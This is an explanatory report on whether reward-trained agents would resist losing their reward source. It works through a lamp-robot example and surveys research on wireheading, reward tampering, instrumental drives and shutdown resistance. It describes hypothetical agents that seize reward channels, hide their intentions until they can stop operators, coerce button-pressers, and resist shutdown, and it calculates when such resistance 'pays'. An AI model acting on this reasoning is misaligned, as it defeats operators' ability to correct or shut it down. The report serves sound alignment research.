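# Would a reward-trained agent resist losing its source of reward?

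## The question and the ideas it rests on

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, and a training process gives it a number, called reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. Reward usually comes with something in the world, such as an object, a place, a button that a person presses or a grader who approves. The agent may come to pursue that thing, which this report calls the reward source. People sometimes have good reasons to take the source away, move it or change how much reward it gives. The question is whether the agent would act to stop them.

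In a simple example, a robot moves around a room, one square per time step, and earns 1 point for every step it spends beside a lamp. After long training, it goes straight to the lamp and stays there. Then a caretaker comes to remove the lamp or move it to another corner. The robot might stay where it is and earn nothing, wander about, or follow the lamp to its new corner. It might also leave the lamp early to shut the door on the caretaker, or fetch the lamp back afterwards. We can't tell from its training record which of these it would do, because in training it only had to find the lamp, and nobody tried to take it.

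### Learning from reward

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto traces the word "reinforcement" to experiments on animal learning, where it meant an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat a response in the same situation. In the machine version, time is divided into steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, which here gives the positions of the robot, the lamp and the caretaker. It then picks an action, such as moving to the next square. One step later, it receives a reward, here 1 or 0, and enters a new state. The agent chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state.

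The agent tries to maximise its reward over time, with later reward counted for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a point that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. For a robot that will stand beside the lamp forever, this is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 points when γ is 0.9 and 100 points when γ is 0.99. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so the lamp's disappearance in five steps would not affect what it does now. Barto notes that a reinforcement learner often has to forgo immediate reward to obtain more over the long run. Resistance would involve this kind of sacrifice, since the robot would leave the lamp now to keep it later.

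How the agent arrives at its policy matters a good deal. In model-free learning it makes no prediction of what an action will lead to, and reward simply strengthens whatever the agent did before the reward came. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a score Q for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose all scores start at zero, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. The first time the robot steps onto the square beside the lamp, it earns 1 point and the score for that move rises to 0.5. On the next walk, the move before that one earns nothing, but it leads to a square whose best score is now 0.5, so its own score rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over many walks the scores spread outwards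 until the highest-scoring move from every square leads towards the lamp. The table of scores contains no prediction that a caretaker could take the lamp. If the robot's description of the state leaves out the lamp, the robot will keep walking to the old square after the lamp is gone, until enough unrewarded visits have lowered the scores.

In model-based learning, the agent also learns to predict which state and reward will follow each action, and it plans by using those predictions to work out where different sequences of actions would lead. Even if it had never lost a lamp before, a robot that learns this way could see the caretaker walking towards the lamp, predict an empty corner and no more points, and compare that future with the one in which it shuts the door.

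The division is less clear in large neural networks. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) mention that other researchers have studied cases where the learned model is itself an optimiser. A network produced by model-free training might therefore still plan. Training may also have ended by the time the caretaker arrives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a trained agent keeps acting for the reward its training led it to expect, even if it never receives any in deployment. Disconnecting the point counter would therefore not by itself keep the robot away from the lamp.

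### Four kinds of interference

Everitt and colleagues write the reward at time t as R(Sₜ; Θ), where Sₜ is the state and Θ is the settings that determine how many points the reward function gives for that state. The reward function is physically implemented, typically as a program running on a nearby computer. A caretaker can therefore change the state, the reward function's settings, or the agent's actions. Removal and relocation both change the state, but they leave the robot with very different prospects.

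| Interference | What the caretaker does | What changes | Reward the robot can still earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Takes the lamp away for good | The state | None from the lamp |
| Relocation | Puts the lamp in another corner that the robot can reach | The state | The full rate, after a walk |
| Interruption | Holds or steers the robot for a time and leaves the lamp alone | The robot's actions | The full rate, once the interruption ends |
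| Change to the reward function | Edits the program so that the lamp pays less, or something else pays | The settings Θ | Whatever the new rule pays |

Removing the lamp and setting the lamp's reward to zero have the same effect on the points the robot receives afterward. However, the robot would have to act at the lamp to prevent the removal and at the computer to prevent the edit. A planning agent may also rate the two changes differently, depending on whether it judges the future by its current rule or by the points a new rule would give it.

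Much of the literature concerns another interference, shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for language-model agents that covers shutdown, replacement, restriction and retraining. Retraining is close to a change of reward function, and some restrictions resemble interruption. The robot loses as many lamp points from shutdown as from removal of the lamp, but after removal it is still running and can look for reward elsewhere. An argument that agents would avoid shutdown therefore needs some adjustment before it applies to the lamp's removal.

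### What counts as resistance

Resistance means giving something up to prevent, delay or undo an interference. The definition is deliberately narrow because much of what an agent does after losing its reward source can look like protest.

When the lamp goes, the robot's score falls, as any agent's would. The robot may keep returning to the empty corner because its estimates are out of date, or move erratically because it has never been in a room without a lamp. It may also walk to the lamp's new place, as it was trained to do. None of this is resistance. But suppose the robot leaves the lamp while it is still giving reward and spends three steps shutting the door that the caretaker is about to use. The robot has given up three points, most likely because the closed door keeps the lamp in the room. The same goes for a robot that drags the lamp back to the old corner when joining it in the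 new one would have been quicker.

The obstructing action must be worse for the robot in every other respect, because otherwise an observer can't infer the action's purpose. For example, a robot beside the lamp may be in the caretaker's way, but it would have stood there anyway because that is where the points are.

Zhang and colleagues similarly define self-preservation by behaviour, as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. They treat the reason an agent gives as separate information and make no claim about intent. They exclude three kinds of behaviour that can look similar: first verifying what it has been told or trying a milder remedy within its rights, declining the whole exercise, and doing the entire job badly. Their definition does not require the agent to give anything up. A language model has no points to lose in the middle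 of a conversation, so the nearest equivalent is the task or instruction it sets aside. Their four forms of self-preservation are open argument, delay, covert distortion (such as claiming a step the agent never took) and direct intervention (such as cancelling a shutdown). Moving the lamp is an intervention, and a robot that can talk could use the other three forms as well.

### Where the worry came from

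The older concern is about agents that seize the channel through which reward reaches them. In 1954 Olds and Milner gave a rat a bar that sent current into the reward centre of its brain. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes their paper as the original one on wireheading. Researchers now also use the term for machines that take over their own reward signal. In a wiki entry, Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early argument about this problem in AIXI, a mathematical model of an optimal reinforcement learner. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) lists social questions about a robot with AIXI for a brain, including whether it would manipulate or threaten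 its teacher to get more reward.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) imagine programmers who reward AIXI by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. AIXI then uses its intelligence to take control of the button, because this brings in more reward than working out what the programmers want. Demski and Garrabrant think that building the button into the agent does not remove this motive if the agent understands the situation. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explain that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to come from a physical sensor or set of transistors, which an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with. They add that when a person is part of the process that produces the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

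*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published 2008) makes a broader argument, about goals in general. Its standard illustration is a chess robot, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) goes through the steps. The robot's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, rewards winning games. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that future ranks very low. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore form the subgoal of preventing the unplugging. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It would also resist an edit that made it play checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess.

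Much the same argument applies if we replace the power supply with the lamp. The robot earns no points without the lamp, so it should keep the lamp in the room. But this version assumes that the robot looks far enough ahead for the loss to matter, that it can predict what the caretaker will do, and that it has nothing else to weigh against the lamp. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions the last assumption. Staying in operation may help an agent achieve any one of many goals, but an agent with several goals won't necessarily avoid shutdown, because some of them, such as respect for human preferences, may favor allowing it. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each one. Suppose the lamp robot loses 20 points whenever it obstructs the caretaker. With γ at 0.9, its whole future beside the lamp is worth 10 points,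 so it still has a reason to keep the lamp but a stronger reason to let the caretaker take it.

Omohundro's wording allows for this, since it describes the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The two sides disagree less about the logic than about how often real agents will meet its conditions, which has to be settled separately for each agent.

### What a judge has to establish

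To judge a particular agent, we need to know what it wants, meaning the outcome its behaviour steers towards. The word implies no feeling. The lamp robot might want the lamp, the points, or the corner where the lamp has always stood, and its behaviour would look the same in all three cases until somebody moved something. Steven Byrnes argues in *Reward button alignment* (2025) that wanting a person to press the reward button is different from wanting reward itself, just as wanting to eat when hungry is different from wanting reward. The robot has a reason to guard the lamp if it wants the lamp, but not if it wants the corner.

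The judge also needs to know whether the agent would gain reward by resisting. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. A robot that cannot reach the door fails the first condition, and one that would earn just as much in the lamp's new corner may fail the second. Even when both conditions hold, the points at stake must exceed those the robot gives up by resisting.

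An action can increase an agent's reward without the agent ever discovering it. A model-free robot can learn the habit of shutting a door only if it happened to do so in training and got more reward afterward. A planning robot can work out the move without having tried it, but only if its predictions cover doors and caretakers. A robot may also shut the door when it has nothing to gain, if training rewarded shutting doors for some unrelated reason. Anyone judging whether an agent would resist therefore has to ask what it has already learned to do about interference and what it could work out on the spot.

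Finally, we need to look at what the agent does when someone tries to take away its source of reward, such as the robot's lamp. The evidence has to come from actions because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, an agent can object to a step and still carry it out, or agree to it and then stall. A lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, since a robot that lets the caretaker take the lamp may not want to keep it, or may have had no way to stop the caretaker, such as a door it could close.

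## What the agent may have learned to want

The lamp robot's behaviour in training fits several different aims. These aims lead to different behaviour when the caretaker arrives, because each would be obstructed by a different kind of interference.

### Five candidates

The robot may have learned only a habit of movement, such as going left from one square, up from the next, and standing still in the corner. In that case, it will walk its route even after the lamp is gone, and the caretaker's plans give it no reason to do anything else.

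The robot may have learned to seek the corner where the lamp has always stood. This is more than a habit, because the robot will find a way around a chair in its path. It does not care if the lamp is removed, but it would have a reason to object if the caretaker walled off the corner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a well-known case in which researchers moved a game-playing agent's coin, and the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

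The robot may want the lamp itself. If so, removing the lamp would take away everything the robot wants, while moving it would only make the robot walk to it. Setting the lamp's points to zero would take away nothing it wants, although further training under the new rule might change what it wants.

If the caretaker enters the points by hand, the robot may have learned to seek the caretaker's approval. If it wants the caretaker to be satisfied, it has no reason to keep a lamp that the caretaker wants gone. But it may instead have learned to want the caretaker to type a 1, which would give it a reason to care about the keyboard and whoever sits at it.

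Or the robot may want the reward signal, meaning the points as they arrive. It would then care about the lamp only as a way to get points, and would abandon it if the caretaker's new rule gave more points for something else.

| What the robot wants | Cost of removal | Cost of relocation | Cost of interruption | Cost of a new reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a habit | None | None | None | None |
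| The corner | None | None | Time in the corner | None directly |
| The lamp | Everything | A walk | Time beside the lamp | None directly |
| The caretaker's satisfaction | None, if the caretaker wants it | None, if the caretaker wants it | None, if the caretaker wants it | None, if the caretaker wants it |
| The points | All the lamp's points | The points missed on the walk | The points missed meanwhile | Depends on what the new rule pays |

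An agent can also want more than one of these. In an earlier essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, which an agent weighs against its other desires, from a strong one, in which it cares only about reward.

### Why a capable planner might settle on the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to pursue the reward signal. They analyse an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, and find that it can never separate the signal from what the signal refers to. If people send a large reward to indicate that they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that what they liked was the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

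Cohen goes through the steps in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as reward. Nobody can give the agent a finished model of the world, so it has to work out for itself how its actions lead to reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

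- Box hypothesis: the reward equals the number on the box.
- Camera hypothesis: the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always matched, and more data of the same kind can't show which hypothesis is right. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had described a similar pair of hypotheses, in which the reward might depend on how satisfied the operators are or on the number someone enters at a certain keyboard.

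If the box hypothesis is right, the agent should improve the world, and if the camera hypothesis is right, it should control what the camera sees. An agent that expects to act for a long time therefore gains by finding out which is right. It could test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the equipment sets the reward from what the camera sees, and the agent will drop the box hypothesis.

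From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a high number in front of the camera and make sure that nobody interferes. People would switch the agent off if they noticed, so Cohen expects it to do nothing conspicuous until it can stop them. Cohen also doesn't expect it to settle for a modest defence. If more resources would cut the chance of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million, an agent with no other goal would take them.

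Suppose the program in the lamp room uses a ceiling camera to detect when the robot is beside the lamp. A robot that had gone through these steps would let the caretaker take the lamp as long as a convincing photograph of the lamp stayed in the corner, but it would resist someone who came to unplug the camera.

One of the interviewers suggests putting sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that people have to tell it through some device, such as a button. The agent can then suppose that reward is whatever the camera sees while the button is up, which also fits the new data. Enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis so unwieldy that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like people to look into that.

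The conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen goes through them in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) and discusses how most could fail.

| | Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person does | A narrow task that the agent can master without asking where reward comes from |
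| 2 | It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly | A design that makes it avoid plans that look bad under any plausible hypothesis, or that keeps it close to human behaviour |
| 3 | It has no large built-in bias against the camera hypothesis | A world as small as a chess board |
| 4 | It can test the hypotheses at little cost | A short planning horizon, or an agent that has stopped learning |
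| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | Physical containment of the agent together with its operator |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | An agent no more capable than the people who oppose it |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead the agent to run the test, and 5 and 6 let it protect the signal afterwards. The lamp robot, whose whole world is a grid of squares, fails the first and third. Cohen shows why the third matters with an agent that has only ever encountered chess positions. For that agent, "winning brings reward" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a computer on Earth that simulates chess and stores the result in memory. An agent that works with computers and cameras every day could represent the second explanation with little added complexity. In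 the essay, Cohen gives a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by careless developers will violate at least one assumption. This figure is a personal judgement, not a measurement, and Cohen deliberately skewed it towards optimism.

Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors add, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, that an AI system might start tampering with its reward only after training. They compare it to a bear cub that gets fish from a trainer for doing tricks. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it discovers that it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands, and it loses interest in the tricks. An AI system may likewise have had no chance to tamper with its reward during training. Later it learns how reinforcement learning works and realises that each of its past successes put a high value into a certain memory location. If it could write to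 that location, it would get the maximum reward at every step, even when it could not do what people asked. Bengio and his co-authors consider this the only correct way to generalise for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. Since operators might undo the tampering, the agent also gains a reason to keep itself running and to hide its intentions.

The bear wants fish, which are a source of reward, and takes them without knowing anything about the signals in its brain. This makes it closer to a robot that wants the lamp than to one that wants points. An agent that goes for the memory location, by contrast, has to understand computers and its own training, and it must already care about reward itself rather than the things that came with it.

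### Whether reward becomes the goal at all

Alex Turner disputes that last premise in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In Turner's account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, making them more likely to occur in similar situations. This need not make the agent think about reward. Suppose a person rewards an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The agent's network is processing the trash and the can when the person presses the button, so the update strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, grab it and put it away. Later the agent learns that the button triggers these updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would mainly train itself to press buttons, and less trash would end up in the can, so an agent that wants the trash put away has a reason not to press it.

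Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and does not expect deep reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default. Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward, so selection for high reward is not enough reason to expect a reward optimizer. For example, if the goal is always the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it.

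Others rely on theorems showing that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that those theorems hold only under conditions that real agents don't meet. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one may never try the button. If it pressed the button by accident early on, the reward would reinforce pressing it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

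Even if Turner is right, the AI might not leave people in charge of the button. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in a footnote, says the AI would probably want to control the button anyway, to keep its values from changing in ways it wouldn't endorse. So a robot that cares about the lamp and not about points might still guard the program that awards the points.

In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the policy's probabilities directly. In the original text, however, Turner expects the main lessons to hold in general, while acknowledging that the set-up will affect which values an agent acquires.

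A recent experiment with PPO partly supports each side. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents on two tasks with a reward signal for relieving a need, and capped the total reward from that signal. The agents ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. They clearly did not maximise reward, which supports Turner's point, but they had not come to pursue the task either.

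### Planners, built and learned

Some agents have reward as their goal because programmers built them to search through possible futures and rank them by reward. AIXI works like this, and Turner agrees that it would seize its reward. A software demonstration, *AIXIjs* (2017), puts such an agent in a grid with one special tile. An agent that steps on the tile can replace every later reward with the largest number the program allows, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than it could earn under the ordinary rules. The demonstration illustrates the logic of reward maximisation, but it isn't evidence about whether training produces reward maximisers.

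Practical planners can rarely check the true reward of a future they imagine. As Byrnes explains in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, they learn a model that predicts rewards and a value function that estimates longer-term reward, and they choose the plans that these rate highly. If the robot's value function rates "lamp in the room" highly, the robot will plan to keep the lamp in the room, even when doing so would earn no points. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is a mixed case because it searches ahead using the actual rules of the game but mostly uses a learned estimate to rate the positions where its search stops. The reply that planning algorithms optimize reward is therefore strongest for planners that search all the way to the actual reward.

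Another reply is that a model-free method can produce a planner. Suppose the lamp occasionally switches between two corners during training, and the robot can't see which corner it is in until it gets there. A network without memory can only learn to prefer one corner. After a switch, it keeps going to the wrong one until further training slowly reverses the preference. After training with many switches, a network that remembers its recent rewards will make a few unrewarded visits to the old corner and then go to the other one, even with its weights frozen. The training process only reinforces rewarded behavior, but the network it produced uses reward as information and changes its plans accordingly. Limiting the claim to model-free methods, as Turner does, therefore doesn't settle what a large network trained by such a method will pursue.

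In the essay, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, each of them 50 times. To do well, it has to spend its first attempts at each game finding out what raises the score. Cohen concludes that an agent with this ability deliberately optimizes reward and would discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. Turner cites people as a counterexample, since they mostly don't live for the reward signals in their brains. Cohen answers that people are born with many drives that no reward taught them, so they are poor evidence about agents that learned everything from reward.

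The video games show that a capable agent must sometimes model where reward comes from, but such an agent may not want the score for its own sake. It might use the score as a guide to playing well and have no interest in falsifying it. Cohen accepts in the Hear This Idea interview that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" can describe the same agent. So the dispute is largely about assumption 3, that the agent gives serious weight to the idea that reward comes from the equipment.

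### How a visible event becomes a goal

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world and keep learning as they act. When such an agent gets more reward than it predicted, an update raises the value of whatever it was thinking about at that moment or just before. Suppose programmers connect the reward to a button on the wall, and the agent can watch a person press it. Because a press comes right before every reward, these updates raise the value of the press, and the agent comes to want the button to be pressed.

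Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug and expects a few presses to be enough. AlphaZero needed reward millions of times to become good at Go, but a person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can already make elaborate plans to go back. The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent has to experience some presses. Telling it about the button is not enough.
- Other rewards, such as a bonus for curiosity, have to be clearly weaker than the button. Programmers could also switch them off and reset the value function to zero beforehand.
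- The agent has to see the press, for example over a video feed.
- It should already understand the world fairly well before the first press.
- People have to press the button when they have said they will, so that the agent trusts them.

The earlier essay suggests two reasons why the agent would want the press and not the signal that the press sends. First, credit tends to go to events slightly before the reward. Second, learning only corrects errors in prediction, so once the sight of the press predicts the reward accurately, nothing else gains credit. The agent may later find out that the press sends a current down a wire. The current predicts the reward just as well, but the agent learned about it too late to start wanting it. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and gives the example of candy. We learn as children that eating candy is good, and learning as adults about the neural signals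 involved doesn't make us want the signals. Byrnes thinks that an agent trained with the button probably won't want reward itself, but does not rule it out.

An agent that wants the button pressed would have strong reason to resist its permanent removal, but it would not mind the button being moved to another wall if people kept pressing it. Byrnes is unsure what such an agent would do with enough power. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. One commenter on the essay doubted that the desire would stay fixed on the button, since human addicts sometimes want to be rid of the craving or to find a better drug. Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would try other red buttons, find them disappointing and return to the real one. An agent that had stopped learning would not be corrected in this way.

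Byrnes thinks this is compatible with Turner's account, in which the agent has no wish to press its button. Turner denies that reward-trained agents will inevitably want the button pressed, while Byrnes describes how to produce one that does. Turner also had mainly model-free methods in mind. Both examples follow the principle that reward strengthens whatever the agent is processing when the reward arrives. Turner's agent is dealing with the trash at that moment, while Byrnes's is watching somebody's finger on a button.

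The lamp is as easy to see as the button, and the points start as soon as the robot reaches the lamp. If the robot plans with a learned model, it will therefore probably learn to want the lamp. But the corner is just as visible and predicts the points just as well. As long as the lamp never moves, the error is the same whichever of the two the robot credits, so it may credit either or both.

### When a means becomes an end

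So far the reward function has paid for what its designers intended. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine what happens when it also pays for steps along the way. This happens easily when a program learns the reward function from human choices. People compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. Someone who sees the robot reach the doorway of the lamp's room will prefer that clip, because the lamp comes next. In other words:

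- the person judges by the reward in the clip plus the value of the state where it ends;
- a common learning method assumes that the person judged by the reward in the clip alone.

The method therefore treats expected future reward as immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same starting point, and there is enough data, the learned reward function equals the value function plus a constant, so it rewards reaching the doorway in its own right.

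Their example of the damage has three states. A waiting state gives 0 points, a stepping stone gives -1, and a goal gives a large reward and sends the agent back to the waiting state. Suppose the goal gives 100 points and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time. Going round this loop averages about 0.97 points per step. Now suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives 5 points at the stepping stone, where the agent can choose to stay. Staying then averages 5 points per step under the learned function, while the loop averages about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible average.

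Two features of the environment make this likely. The agent can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can stay for any length of time in a promising state that gives no reward. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, after which the game ended and it could get no more reward. The learned reward function also gave reward for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

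Predicting resistance therefore requires looking at what the learned function rewards, which may differ from what the designers intended. The agent on the ladder would lose everything if someone took the ladder but nothing if someone took the key, even though the key is what its designers had in mind. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down but the learned function rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent can earn more by staying on and repeating those steps. Marklund and colleagues call this self-preservation as an end in itself. They caution that their theorem about severe misalignment covers only the three-state example, and that real reward functions probably won't fit their exact definition of the confusion.

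If the lamp is removed and the lamp robot keeps learning, the score it has learned for the doorway falls again, unless the reward function itself gives reward for the doorway.

### What would decide between the accounts

Training records reveal much about what a given agent may have learned to want. The first thing to check is what the agent could perceive. A robot whose state description leaves out the lamp can't have learned to want the lamp, and an agent that never saw anyone press a button can't have learned to credit the press for its reward. The next thing to check is what varied during training. A robot is very unlikely to have become attached to one corner if the lamp stood in a different place in every episode. If the lamp never moved, we can't tell from the records whether the robot learned to want the lamp or the corner, however long the training lasted. The reward function also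 needs checking for rewards given along the way.

How the agent chooses its actions matters just as much. Turner's argument is strongest for a small network that neither plans nor remembers its rewards, which most likely has a habit or a simple attraction to something it can see. Byrnes's account suggests that a planner with a learned value function may want the most noticeable event that reliably came just before reward. Cohen and colleagues' argument becomes a serious concern when an agent has had to discover what earns reward in many unfamiliar tasks, understands the equipment that delivers its reward, looks far ahead and is still learning. Large general-purpose agents can have all of these features, even if they were trained with a model-free method.

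If the records fit more than one possible goal, researchers have to observe the agent in a situation where those goals lead to different behavior. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer can serve as a test, in which the robot is offered points without the lamp in one corner and the lamp without points in another. The robot needs to know about both offers beforehand, and its learning should be switched off. Otherwise, the trial itself may teach it to go to the points.

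## Working out whether resistance would pay

Suppose the lamp robot has come to want the lamp and plans ahead by comparing the returns it expects from different courses of action. We can find out whether it has a reason to resist by making the same comparison. The numbers below are invented, but the method applies to any agent whose options and rewards we can roughly estimate.

### Staying put or bolting the door

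The robot is beside the lamp, where it earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.9. It correctly predicts that the caretaker will take the lamp after three more steps. It can stay and earn points on all three, or it can spend the first two bolting the door, which earns nothing, and be back beside the lamp for the third. The lamp stays for good if the bolt holds; otherwise the caretaker takes it on schedule.

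A robot that accepts removal earns three points and then nothing:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² = 2.71

If the caretaker moves the lamp to another corner instead, the robot earns the same three points, walks for four steps without reward, and is beside the lamp again from the eighth step onwards. An endless run of points is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if it starts now, so a run that starts seven steps later is worth 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78. Accepting relocation is therefore worth:

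2.71 + 4.78 = 7.49

If the robot guards the lamp successfully, it loses the first two points and earns every later one, which gives 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If it guards the lamp and fails, it earns only the third point, worth 0.81, before the lamp goes. If the lamp is relocated, the robot can still walk to the new corner afterwards and earn another 4.78, for a total of 0.81 + 4.78 = 5.59.

| | Removal | Relocation |
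|---|---|---|
| Accept it | 2.71 | 7.49 |
| Guard and succeed | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Guard and fail | 0.81 | 5.59 |

Let p be the chance that the bolt holds. Guarding against removal pays if

8.1p + 0.81(1 − p) > 2.71, so 7.29p > 1.90, so p > 0.26

and guarding against relocation pays if

8.1p + 5.59(1 − p) > 7.49, so 2.51p > 1.90, so p > 0.76.

With a bolt that holds half the time, the robot should therefore guard the lamp against removal but let the caretaker move it.

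The figure of 1.90 appears in both cases because it is the price of guarding, the two forgone points (1 + 0.9). The other figure is the reward that a successful guard saves. In general, resistance pays if

p × G > C

where C is the discounted reward the agent gives up by resisting and G is the discounted reward that the interference would otherwise cost it. If resisting costs the first k rewards, the interference comes after n steps, and the agent would then miss m rewards before earning again, this becomes

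p > (1 − γᵏ) / [γⁿ(1 − γᵐ)]

For permanent removal, m is infinite and the last bracket equals 1. For our robot, k = 2 and n = 3, and m = 4 under relocation.

Whether guarding is worthwhile depends heavily on the discount factor. At 0.5, an endless run of points is worth only 2, so a robot that is sure its bolt will hold expects 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 from guarding and 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 from accepting removal. For that robot, guarding becomes the better choice only when the discount factor is above about 0.755.

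At a discount factor of 0.99, the chance of success needed to justify resistance falls to 2% for removal but only to 52% for relocation. However patient the robot is, it loses at most four points during a four-step walk and nearly two while bolting the door, so it needs at least an even chance of preventing relocation. The loss from permanent removal, however, keeps growing as the robot becomes more patient. Patience should therefore make an agent much more willing to resist removal but only somewhat more willing to resist relocation.

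### Changing the case

Several changes to the story alter only the number of lamp rewards that a successful guard would save. At a discount factor of 0.9, with guarding still costing 1.90, the thresholds are:

| Rewards saved after the third step | Worth | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | Never pays |
| 3 | 1.98 | 96% |
| 4 | 2.51 | 76% |
| 10 | 4.75 | 40% |
| All of them | 7.29 | 26% |

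If a second lamp gives as much reward as the first and stands two steps away, the robot would miss only two rewards by walking to it, so guarding the first lamp is never worthwhile. If the second lamp stands four steps away, removing the first is no worse for the robot than the relocation already worked out. If the second lamp is at that distance but gives half a point per step, the threshold falls from 76% to 39%.

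The same table applies to training in episodes, where everything resets after a fixed number of steps. If the episode ends before the caretaker arrives, the robot has no reward to protect. If the episode ends two steps after the lamp would have gone, guarding still doesn't increase the robot's total reward. The table also applies when a bolt only delays the caretaker. A three-step delay increases the total only slightly.

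If the caretaker plans to replace the lamp, whether the robot should resist depends on what it wants and whether it trusts the caretaker. If a new lamp immediately goes in the same corner, a robot that is happy with any lamp loses nothing, while a robot attached to the old one is in the same position as if the lamp were simply removed. A robot that would accept a new lamp may still doubt that one is coming. If it is sure its bolt will work, it should guard the old lamp unless it is at least 74% confident of getting the new one. *Reward button alignment* quotes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses a similar problem of trust. Bostrom expects an AI working for promised rewards to worry that the operator will change their mind, demand more or become incapacitated, and thinks these risks together might exceed the risk of trying to seize the rewards.

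Whether resistance is worthwhile also depends on how likely the robot thinks the caretaker's visit is. If it gives the visit only a 20% chance, a perfect bolt saves 0.2 × 7.29 = 1.46 points on average, which is less than the robot loses by using it. A robot that does not foresee the visit will stay beside the lamp. But once the lamp is gone and there is nothing else to earn, it loses no reward by trying to fetch the lamp back, so even a tiny chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Under our narrow definition, that would count as resistance only if the robot gave something up for it, such as a dimmer lamp nearby.

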